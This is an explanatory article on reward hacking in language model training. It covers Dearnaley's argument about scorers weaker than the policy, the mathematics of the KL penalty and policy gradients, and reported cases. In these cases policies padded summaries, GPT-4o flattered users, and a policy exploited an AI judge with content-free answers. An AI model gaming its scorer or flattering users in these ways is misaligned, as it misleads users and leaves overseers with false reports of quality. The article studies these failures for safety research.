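# Reward hacking and the problem of training a model with a scorer weaker than itself

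## The training setup and the claim about scorers

Reward hacking is a failure in machine learning in which a system earns a high score in training without achieving what its designers wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system produces some behaviour, a scorer rates it with a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly scored behaviour more frequent. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after the models have learned from a great deal of text.

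Scorers make mistakes, and when a scorer gives a bad output a high score, training reinforces that output as it would a good one. Some researchers conclude that a safe scorer must be much more capable than the model it trains, which would mean that no safe scorer can exist for the most capable model at any given time. Roger Dearnaley, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to), argued this in two posts in 2025. His argument depends on how reinforcement learning differs from training on fixed examples.

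### One prompt under two kinds of training

A developer training a coding assistant might ask it to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. A language model answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one and appends it to the answer. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over complete answers. Reinforcement learning researchers call a model seen this way the policy.

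Supervised training requires the developer to pair each prompt with an existing answer, such as a correct function from a textbook. The training algorithm calculates how probable the model makes that answer, token by token, then slightly changes the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour) to make the answer more probable. It then moves to the next example in a fixed set. The model never writes an answer of its own during this process. Pretraining, the first phase, in which a language model learns from web pages and books, works this way, with the text itself as the answer. The simplest kind of fine-tuning also works this way, using a smaller set of examples.

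Reinforcement learning on the same prompt starts from the policy's own attempts. Suppose the policy generates four functions. The first is correct. The second sorts the list and returns the middle element, which is right only for lists of odd length. The median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, but this function returns 2 or 3. The third returns the mean, and the fourth crashes. The scorer is a set of unit tests, small programs that run each function on known lists and compare the results with the right ones. The algorithm then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, the adjusted policy generates new attempts, and the cycle repeats many times. If every list in the tests has an odd length, the correct function and the middle-element function both get the top score, and training makes both more common.

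Supervised training and reinforcement learning both change the weights by gradient descent. The algorithm computes how some quantity would change with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly. Dearnaley's posts call supervised training "SGD" (stochastic gradient descent) and contrast it with reinforcement learning, which can suggest that only one of the two uses gradients. They differ in where they get their answers and how they use scores.

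Reinforcement learning can also be done offline, using outputs collected and scored beforehand. Online training, as in the median example, scores outputs that the current policy has just produced.

Developers accept the difficulties of scoring because judging an answer is often easier than writing a good one, and because a policy that makes its own attempts can go beyond its examples. Hasegawa-Johnson's university lecture slides, *Reward Hacking*, illustrate the second point with AlphaGo, a Google program that beat a human Go champion in 2016. AlphaGo first imitated published human games, then improved by reinforcement learning against other versions of itself. In the second game of the 2016 match, most observers thought its move 167 was a mistake. Later analysis suggested that the move had greatly raised AlphaGo's chance of winning by a very small number of points. A scorer that counts only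 wins can reward such a move, which a program would not readily learn from human games.

### What can serve as a scorer

A program check is a scorer made of code, such as a set of unit tests or a program that compares the final line of a maths solution with a known answer. Most of what people ask of a chatbot can't be scored this way, since nobody can write a program that decides whether a letter of condolence is kind. People can judge the letter, but they are slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs many scores.

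The standard answer is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in three steps. People look at outputs from the model, typically two replies to one prompt, and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that reads a reply and returns a number, so that its numbers agree with those preferences as closely as possible. This step is itself supervised training on a fixed set of judgements. Last, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn high numbers from the reward model. With the usual kind of penalty added, the quantity that this last step maximises is

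average of r(x) over outputs x drawn from π, minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x) is the reward model's number for output x, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is calculated by multiplying each possible output's probability under the new policy by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then adding up the results. For example, suppose the old policy began half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Here", and the new one begins 90% with "Sure" and 10% with "Here". Counting only the opening word, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. The KL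 penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where its outputs are similar to those that people have judged and the reward model was trained on.

Developers can also use an AI judge, a language model that reads an output and writes a verdict, sometimes after reasoning in text. They can use any kind of scorer without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the policy generates n outputs for a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that online reinforcement learning typically moves the policy much further, measured in KL divergence, than best-of-n does.

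### Proxy scores and true scores

None of these scorers measures quite what the designers want. The proxy score is the number that a training run maximises, and the true score is the quality that the designers care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose designer rewards it for using bleach because, ordinarily, the more bleach it uses, the more of the office it cleans. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. Bleach use was a fair proxy for cleanliness until it became the target, which is an instance of what economists call Goodhart's law.

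RLHF involves two substitutions of this kind. The judgements of paid raters in a controlled setting stand in for what later users will want, and the reward model stands in for the raters. Lambert thinks even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well the finished chatbot serves people. Since nobody can measure the true score across a whole training run, experimenters often use a larger "gold" reward model in its place.

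Reward hacking occurs when the policy finds outputs that score high on the proxy but fail to serve the designers' purpose. In an example from Hasegawa-Johnson's slides, programmers wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The system learned to flip the red brick upside down. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when optimising an imperfect proxy reward function leads to poor performance according to the true reward function, and they present this as the first formal definition. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines it more loosely as gaining high reward by exploiting mismatches between the reward and the designer's preferences.

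In the bleach and brick examples, the scorer runs as its makers built it. A system might instead interfere with the scoring itself, for instance by altering the sensor that counts points in a board game. Reward hacking covers both kinds of behavior. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls interference with the scoring "reward tampering" and uses "reward gaming" only for exploiting a score that is wrong.

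Overoptimisation is a related idea, but it describes a stage of a training run rather than a trick. Early on, the proxy score and the true score usually rise together. Overoptimisation begins when the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls. For example, a reward model may give higher scores to long, confident replies because the raters tended to pick them. At first the policy moves from curt answers to fuller ones, which helps users. Later it adds padding and unearned certainty, which the reward model still scores highly. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy can score well with the reward model even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect how good its replies are.

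### Dearnaley's argument

The fullest statement of the claim about scorers is by Dearnaley (2025), in *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a post of May 2025 on the forum LessWrong. He calls the policy the learner and the scorer the rater. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Reinforcement learning sets a learner against a rater. Training pushes the learner towards whatever earns a good rating, so it will almost certainly exploit any flaw that yields a better rating than the behaviour deserves, provided that exploiting the flaw is no harder than doing the task properly.
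2. A rater reliable enough to withstand this must be much smarter than the learner, so that it is unlikely to have any flaws that the learner can find.
3. Nobody can build a rater much smarter than the most capable learner.
4. Training on curated examples carries no such incentive. If 99% of the examples show good behaviour and 1% bad, the trained model should behave well about 99% of the time, at least in situations like those in the examples.

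He concludes that reinforcement learning cannot work safely for systems at or above human level, so developers will have to stop using it for alignment and should rely on curated training data instead.

The first premise can hold even when the rater is good. Dearnaley allows that the ratings may be correct almost everywhere, since on his account the learner is in effect searching for the places where they are too generous. The learner does not need intentions either. In the median example, training rewarded the faulty function even though nothing was aiming at the gap in the tests. Dearnaley considers online training the worse case because the learner's own behaviour determines what the rater has to judge, so the rater must be accurate on anything the learner might do. In offline training, the rater only has to be right about a set of examples that someone has collected. That helps during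 training, but the finished policy did not produce those examples, and it may behave differently from them once people use the model.

Dearnaley (2025) had already put the second premise more bluntly in January, in *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, where he wrote that the scorer "has to be smarter than the model it's trying to reinforce", or else the model can find some way to hack the reward. In the May version, he says the scorer must be "much smarter" and explains that a large margin makes an exploitable flaw unlikely. He does not define "smarter", which could mean having more parameters, better results on general tests, or greater skill at judging. A scorer could be ahead of the policy on one of these and behind on another.

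In his view, human raters do not solve the problem raised by the third premise, because they are expensive and fallible, respond to flattery, and would be less intelligent than any superhuman system they rated. But the premise applies only at the frontier, since a company training a small model can use its largest model as the scorer. In that case, the condition in the second premise may well hold.

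In the discussion under the May post, a commenter asked whether reinforcement learning might be the only route to very capable systems, whatever its merits for alignment. Dearnaley replied that he had the same worry about training for capabilities, because a frontier system at or above human level would also find the flaws in those ratings. But he thought proof checking might be an exception. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, and it might have no flaws to exploit, however clever the author of the proof. He could not see how anyone would build the equivalent for alignment, where the score must reflect whether behaviour accords with human values.

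Dearnaley's later writing is milder. The May title had asked whether developers had now solved inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its training was meant to instil. In a comment under *Claude is Now Alignment Pretrained* (2026), he called that title intentionally provocative and claimed only a significant advance. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* (2026), he grants that developers have mostly replaced hand-written reward functions with scorers that learn from large amounts of human text. He thinks this has reduced and changed the problem of reward hacking without removing it, and that the problem often gets harder with more capable models. He writes that minimising the use of reinforcement learning, or eliminating it if possible, "seems advisable".

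### Where the argument comes from

The idea that learner and scorer are in a contest is at least nine years older than Dearnaley's posts, and he cites its earlier proponents. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a learning system has, in some sense, an adversarial relationship with its reward function. In their hypothetical example, an agent finds a bug in the code that computes its reward. The designer sees a bug, but for the agent it is part of how the environment works, and using it is as valid a strategy as any other. They also gave a reason to expect more of this over time, which is that more complex agents have more strategies available, so it is more likely that one of them is a workable hack.

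The same paper contains a version of the second premise. An ordinary reward function is static and cannot respond to attempts to game it, so Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing it with an agent that would search for situations the learner rates as high-reward but a human would label as low-reward. They added that this checking agent would have to be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the learner, but did not explain the sense. They drew no conclusion against reinforcement learning. Their other suggestions included capping the reward, testing the code that computes it, and keeping the learner from finding out how its reward is produced, none of which requires a more capable scorer.

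Casper and colleagues restated the first premise for RLHF. The reward model learns what humans approve of, which is not the same as what is good, so a policy can exploit the difference. They class this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning no improvement within the method will fully remove it. Developers can avoid RLHF, as Dearnaley does, or compensate with other safety measures. Casper and colleagues also credit RLHF with reducing reward hacking compared with hand-written reward functions.

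*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed learned reward models as a general route to alignment. It said that a better reward model can, in principle, solve reward gaming, but described whether this works in practice as "arguably one of the biggest open questions" and possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

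## Why reinforcement learning finds a scorer's errors and imitation does not

Dearnaley argues that reinforcement learning can make a rare fault common, while supervised training leaves it rare. Suppose a chatbot answers the same technical question 100 times. Ninety-nine replies are honest attempts, and one merely assures the user that the problem is now solved. The scorer overrates this worthless reply. Supervised training on examples with the same mix leaves such replies at about 1% of the total, but reinforcement learning can raise them to nearly 100% if the scorer overrates them enough.

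### The two gradients

Both kinds of training adjust the weights using a quantity written ∇ log π(y). For an output y, this is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of y's probability fastest. Leaving out the prompt, the average update is proportional to

supervised training: the average of ∇ log π(y) over outputs y in the example set

reinforcement learning: the average of (r(y) − b) × ∇ log π(y) over outputs y drawn from π

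The supervised expression comes from the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log π(y) over the examples. *GFT* (2026), a paper on moving from imitation to reward-based fine-tuning, points out that these examples come from the expert data, not from the current policy's samples. In the reinforcement learning expression, the policy gradient, r(y) is the score and b is a baseline, often the mean score of a group of outputs for the same prompt. Training makes outputs that score above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes supervised training as a policy gradient with every weight fixed at 1 and the baseline at 0. Every example then counts equally, whether it is good or bad and whether or not the model already produces it.

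The chatbot example reduces these expressions to something simpler. Let p be the trick's current share of the policy's replies, q its share of the example set, and d the trick's score minus an honest reply's score. Suppose a single adjustable number, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), determines how often the policy uses the trick. The average push on that number is then

supervised training: q − p

reinforcement learning: p(1 − p) × d

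The supervised push disappears when p equals q. If the trick's rate rises above 1%, the honest examples bring it back down, and if it falls below 1%, the one bad example in 100 raises it again. In reinforcement learning, the push toward the trick stays positive as long as the scorer prefers it, however common the trick becomes. The push is weak at first because the policy rarely produces the trick and so rarely earns the reward for it. By the time the trick makes up half of all replies, the push is about 25 times as strong as it was at 1%.

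Supervised training can also be written as an average over the policy's own outputs. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) does this by giving a reward of 1 to an output that exactly matches the example and 0 to every other output, then dividing by the policy's probability of producing the match. An example that the policy would rarely produce gets a large weight that cancels the effect of its rarity, so the policy's existing habits do not affect how much each example counts. The paper uses this form only for theoretical analysis, and it attributes the weaker generalisation of supervised training to the same division. If that is right, the division that keeps a trick found in 1% of the examples at 1% of the model's outputs also makes the model generalise less well.

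A model trained by imitation also matches its examples only approximately. In a footnote to *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, Dearnaley allows that regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions during training), sampling temperature (a setting that makes likely tokens more or less dominant) and statistical noise can all make the model's behaviour differ from the examples. None of these systematically pushes the model towards whatever a scorer overrates.

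### How far the KL penalty lets a trick grow

With the usual KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀). The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which takes three steps to derive.

1. Define a candidate policy π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get r(x) = β ln(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z.
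3. Put this expression for r(x) into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, leaving β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy π. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective is highest when π equals π\*, which gives each output a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

In the chatbot example, the odds of the trick start at 1 to 99. If every honest reply gets the same score and the scorer overrates the trick by 5β, the formula multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148. The odds become 148 to 99, and the trick's share rises to 60%. If the scorer overrates it by 10β, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the share is 99.6%.

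An error of 5β can be small. Reward models usually learn from preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters pick reply A over reply B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If β is 0.1, an error of 5β is half a unit of reward, and the reward model predicts that raters would choose the trick over an honest reply 62% of the time. At 10β the prediction is 73%. So a scorer that only mildly favours the trick in any one comparison can produce a policy that uses it in nearly every reply.

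A trick's rarity gives limited protection, because its odds grow exponentially with the amount by which the scorer overrates it. A trick that starts in 1 in 100 replies must be overrated by about 4.6β to reach half of all replies. One that starts in 1 in a million must be overrated by about 13.8β, so a trick that is ten thousand times rarer requires only three times the error.

A larger β helps. If the developer doubles it, the error that was worth 5β is worth only 2.5β, and the trick rises to only 11% of replies. But the same change would also hold an unusually good answer to 11% if it were just as rare and scored as highly, because the formula doesn't account for whether a reply deserved its score. The formula gives only the end point of training, and actual runs may stop well short of it. How far a model can be optimised against a flawed score before the losses outweigh the gains is a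 separate question.

### Imitating the scorer's favourites

A scorer's errors can also spread without any policy gradient. Suppose a model uses the trick in 1% of its replies, and the scorer always ranks the trick above an honest reply, even if only slightly. A developer uses best-of-16 sampling, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 replies to each prompt. The kept reply uses the trick whenever at least one of the 16 does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the kept replies by ordinary supervised training, and the model copies them faithfully, it will use the trick in about 15% of its replies. A second round of the same sampling and training raises that share to about 92%.

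Each round of training reproduced its examples at their original rate, as Dearnaley says supervised training does. The selection between rounds caused the amplification. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that if a reward model determines which outputs go into the next training set, repeated retraining maximises the expected reward, even though the model being trained never has access to the reward function. The paper's motivating case is image generators, whose users pick their favourite among several versions of a picture and post it online, where it may become training data for later models. Even pretraining on web data can therefore include a slow loop of this kind.

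Developers use faster loops deliberately. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists several methods, including STaR and ReST, that fine-tune a language model on data it generated, possibly after filtering. It treats ordinary supervised fine-tuning as the special case in which every accepted output has a reward of 1 and the data distribution is fixed and independent of the model. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training AI agents, observes that methods that filter and fine-tune have no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so only the limited number of training rounds keeps them close to it. These methods also tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning at generating text, especially in reasoning, and a developer who switches to them still has to deal with the scorer's errors.

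The connection is mathematical as well as practical. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that supervised training on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short proof for the case where an output is either accepted or rejected:

1. The reinforcement learning objective is the probability that the policy produces an accepted output. Rewrite it as an average over outputs from the model that supplied the data, giving each accepted output the weight u, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.
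2. For any positive u, u is at least 1 + ln u. Replacing u with 1 + ln u can therefore only lower the average.
3. Apart from constants, what remains is the average log-probability of the accepted outputs, which is what supervised training maximises.

The bound is tight when u is near 1 and loose when the policy has moved far from the source of the data, so one round of fine-tuning on a fixed dataset is a weak form of reinforcement learning. Collecting new outputs from the updated model and filtering them tightens the bound again, and training resumes pushing the model towards high scores.

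Dearnaley's contrast between SGD and reinforcement learning obscures the important distinction between data that depend on the score and data that do not. Data can also depend on the score to different degrees. If a filter accepts every trick and half of the honest replies, filtering a fixed set once raises the trick's share from 1% to about 2%. The share stays there unless someone samples from the new model and filters again. This supports Dearnaley's claim that automated tools for cleaning a training set need to work well only on the material in that set, but it does not show that every cross-entropy update is safe.

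### Who chooses what the scorer has to judge

Before training, the scorer in the chatbot example misjudges one reply in 100, so a developer who tests it on the starting policy's replies will measure 99% accuracy. Once 60% of replies use the trick, the same scorer misjudges 60% of replies, and at 99.6% it misjudges almost all of them. Online training keeps moving the policy's outputs towards the scorer's errors, so high accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to the scorer's accuracy at the end of training.

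Online training can also find scorer errors that were too rare to appear at the start. Suppose that one in 100 of the replies with the false assurance also includes an invented test result, which the scorer overrates even more. At first this combination appears in one reply in 10,000, so a fixed set of 1,000 replies collected for offline training would probably contain no example to reward. If the false assurance spreads to 60% of replies and the proportion of those with invented results stays the same, the combination appears in six replies out of every 1,000. Online training will now sample it and reward it. Dearnaley notes that developers typically use online training for alignment.

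Offline training does not prevent overoptimisation, however. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an offline method, trains the policy on recorded preferences with no separate reward model. It uses the formula from step 2 of the KL derivation in reverse, to compute rewards from the policy. In that formula, the reward of a reply equals β ln(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. This term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. The policy's probabilities therefore define an implicit score, and DPO adjusts the policy until the scores agree with the choices that people made.

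Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. For all three methods, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With a weak KL constraint, most runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest did better, and with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

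Preference data tend to favour longer replies, so Rafailov and colleagues tried correcting for length, but this did not remove the overoptimisation. A developer could not have relied on the usual training statistics to catch the decline, because for DPO and SLiC the accuracy of the implicit scores on preference pairs had almost no relation to the quality of the summaries.

In ordinary RLHF, researchers largely blame overoptimisation on a reward model that has to score replies unlike those it learned from. DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new replies, so Rafailov and colleagues looked for another cause and found one in the loss function, which depends only on the gap between the two replies in each recorded pair. The policy can make both replies less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability moves to other replies. For example, there might be three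 possible answers and two contradictory recorded preferences, one for the first answer over the second and one for the reverse. A policy that splits its probability between those two answers minimises the loss, but so does one that puts nearly all of it on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single recorded preference, all three methods they tested moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

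This result fits poorly with Dearnaley's scheme, because *The Best Way to Align an LLM* lists DPO under fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. If we classify methods by whether their data depend on a score, DPO is much closer to reinforcement learning, since each recorded choice is a judgement of which reply is better. But the experiment does not cleanly show a policy exploiting a scorer's errors. Rafailov and colleagues say that reward hacking is not well defined for these methods, and some of the damage comes from what the data leave undetermined. The experiment also relied on another language model to judge quality.

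*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared online and offline training using the IPO loss for both, so the main difference was the source of the replies. The offline version learned from a fixed set of pairs. The online version sampled new pairs from the current policy, and a preference model trained on the same fixed set ranked them. A separate "golden" preference model judged quality on four tasks covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Both versions eventually got worse as they moved away from the starting policy. Somewhat unexpectedly, though, the online policies were generally better at the same KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four tasks.

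Tang and colleagues found that neither the narrower coverage of the offline data nor its lower quality could convincingly explain the gap, and larger policies did not close it. Offline training improved when its data came from a policy close to the starting one, as the data does early in online training. Swamy et al. (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, find most support for an explanation that applies when good replies are easier to recognise than to produce. A fairly simple reward model can then learn to recognise them from the preference data. Reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that are optimal for such simple reward models, so it needs less data than offline training.

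These findings are compatible with Dearnaley's argument about exposure, but they count against predicting that online training will produce a worse policy at moderate distances from the starting policy. Online training relies more on the scorer, but it also corrects the policy on the replies it actually gives, which offline training cannot do. Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from the start, in a controlled setting and without state-of-the-art models, so their results do not show what happens when a much more capable policy trains online for far longer.

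### Whether "adversarial" is the right word

The push towards the trick is p(1 − p) × d, where p is how often the policy uses the trick and d is how much better the trick scores. It would be the same for a simple table of probabilities with no knowledge of the scorer. So although Dearnaley calls reinforcement learning "inherently adversarial" and writes that the learner will "ruthlessly" exploit the rater's flaws, the mathematics doesn't require an opponent.

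Reinforcement learning selects for errors that raise the score, so a scorer's worst mistakes can matter more than its average accuracy. A scorer that was right 99% of the time would do little harm if its errors turned up at random. This selection happens whether or not the policy has any aims.

A trained policy might still acquire aims of its own, but Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward would generally not be one of them. His example is an agent whose trainer presses a reward button each time the agent puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever processing led the agent to put the rubbish away. The agent may later learn that the button produces the reward, but training has never strengthened a tendency to pursue the button, so Turner expects the agent to keep tidying. He compares this with evolution, which selected for passing on genes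 without producing animals that try to maximise their genetic fitness.

Turner's essay covers policy-gradient methods such as the one in the chatbot example, but he writes that he had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. This is a serious gap because such a model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. It could therefore reason about the scorer early on, and training would strengthen that reasoning whenever it led to higher reward.

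Even if Turner is right, Dearnaley's first premise still holds, because a policy can pick up a trick without wanting reward. But the premise should be narrower. Dearnaley writes as if the learner searched everywhere for overestimates, whereas a policy gradient can strengthen only what the policy produces. If a trick starts with a probability of one in a trillion and the scorer overrates it by 30β, the exponential formula puts its final share at about 91%. Yet a run that draws a million replies will almost certainly never produce the trick, unless other changes to the policy make it more common first. Turner makes a similar point about the theorems that guarantee reinforcement learning will reach the best-scoring policy. Their conditions do not hold for real systems, which will not try every action. The scorer therefore needs to be right only about the outputs that training leads to. This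 is easier than being right about every possible output, but the developer does not know in advance which outputs training will lead to.

Some systems do search for high scores. The LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen objected to Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero look ahead through many possible moves and favour those with the best predicted outcome. A language system built to search possible replies for the one a learned scorer rates highest would be adversarial in a nearly literal sense, and it might find the one-in-a-trillion trick even if it had never produced it by habit.

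Turner opposes building such systems. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he considers an agent that cares only about how many diamonds an extremely smart person thinks a plan will produce. Because the agent cares about this estimate and not the diamonds themselves, it has a reason to look for plans that the person will overrate. Turner calls robust grading, meaning grading that can withstand this kind of search, "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

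Turner therefore shares Dearnaley's pessimism about building an unexploitable scorer, and his example suggests that making the scorer smarter is not enough. He proposes a different remedy, which is to keep using rewards in training but use them to shape an agent that cares about the task itself. He thinks this could work even with a reward that is far from robust. The scorer would not need to outmatch the finished agent, because that agent would have no reason to deceive it. The proposal depends on being able to predict what a series of rewards will strengthen. In the chatbot example, the rewards would strengthen the habit of assuring users that their problems are solved.

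Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, objects to the word "hacking". He thinks the model has done what it was trained to do, which is to find a high point of the reward function, and that the fault is in the specification when the designers dislike the result. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), teaches the same idea through King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food and his daughter.

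If the fault lies in the specification, Dearnaley's second premise states the wrong requirement, or at least only part of the right one. In the median example, a more intelligent program running the odd-length tests would still pass the faulty function, while a single test with four different numbers would catch the error. The scorer lacked information about what the designers wanted. A more capable scorer helps to the extent that it can supply that information, for example by guessing what a median function is for.

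Millidge does not find this reassuring in the long run. For open-ended tasks, no short list of extra tests would complete the specification, and he expects stronger optimisation to keep finding whatever the designers left out. He adds that even a more intelligent reward model would have only a limited supply of human judgements to learn from, while a policy can collect as many verdicts from it as the developer's computers allow.

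## Cases in which a learned scorer was exploited

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) ran into the limits of a reward model trained on human judgements. They used RLHF to train a policy to write short summaries of Reddit posts. This worked well when they optimized the policy only moderately against the reward model. Even after a correction for length, people preferred the best policy's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written about 65% of the time.

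### Summaries and the drift towards length

To see how far the training could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit users. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

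The reward model was given the same post and summary as the labellers, and ordinary tests revealed few problems. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the project's larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. On news articles, which it had never been trained on, it agreed with labellers almost as often as they agreed with each other. However, it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The researchers found the decline in quality only because they asked people to judge the heavily trained policies' output.

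In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a policy's gain in reward comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to open-ended questions, upvotes on a technical forum, and machine-generated preferences between conversational replies. On the human-rated set, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On the machine-generated set 27% remained, and on the technical forum set, where answers were already close to the length limit, 53% did.

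Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that considered only length and gave the highest reward at a fixed target length. On the human-rated set, simulated raters built from OpenAI models preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained with the learned reward model. The simulated raters may also favor long answers, which would inflate both figures. That bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to add length through more descriptive text.

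People picked the longer answer in only 56% of the human-rated pairs, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The model learned most pairs with little confidence, and length would have predicted the preferred answer in most of the pairs it learned confidently. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation on this set, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked much better on the technical forum data, where the policy trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers than it had at the start, and the simulated raters preferred them to the standard policy's answers.

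### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In Lambert's example, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model congratulated them on "stepping into something very big".

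OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal was informative, but OpenAI found that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. A rating of one reply also reveals little about how the user will fare over weeks of conversation. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

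The evidence does not justify blaming the buttons alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If so, the older scorer had limited flattery adequately before the update. OpenAI has published no experiment that separates these causes.

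OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but OpenAI's trials of this kind are partly measured by thumbs ratings, so they are a weak check on a reward based on the same ratings. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong, and the problem became clear after two days of monitoring ordinary use.

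### Judges that accept empty answers

In one common arrangement, an AI judge reads a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and decides only whether the two answers match. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as this kind of judge. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only the sort of phrase that introduces a solution, which the judge kept marking correct. Answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting policy surged.

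They then tested ten content-free answers, some of them stray symbols and the rest opening phrases with nothing after them, on a range of judges using five sets of questions. The Qwen judge accepted them 67% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. The same Qwen judge was reliable on ordinary answers, where its agreement with human graders was 0.88 by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). That test could not have exposed the flaw, because ordinary answers from a working policy don't include empty ones.

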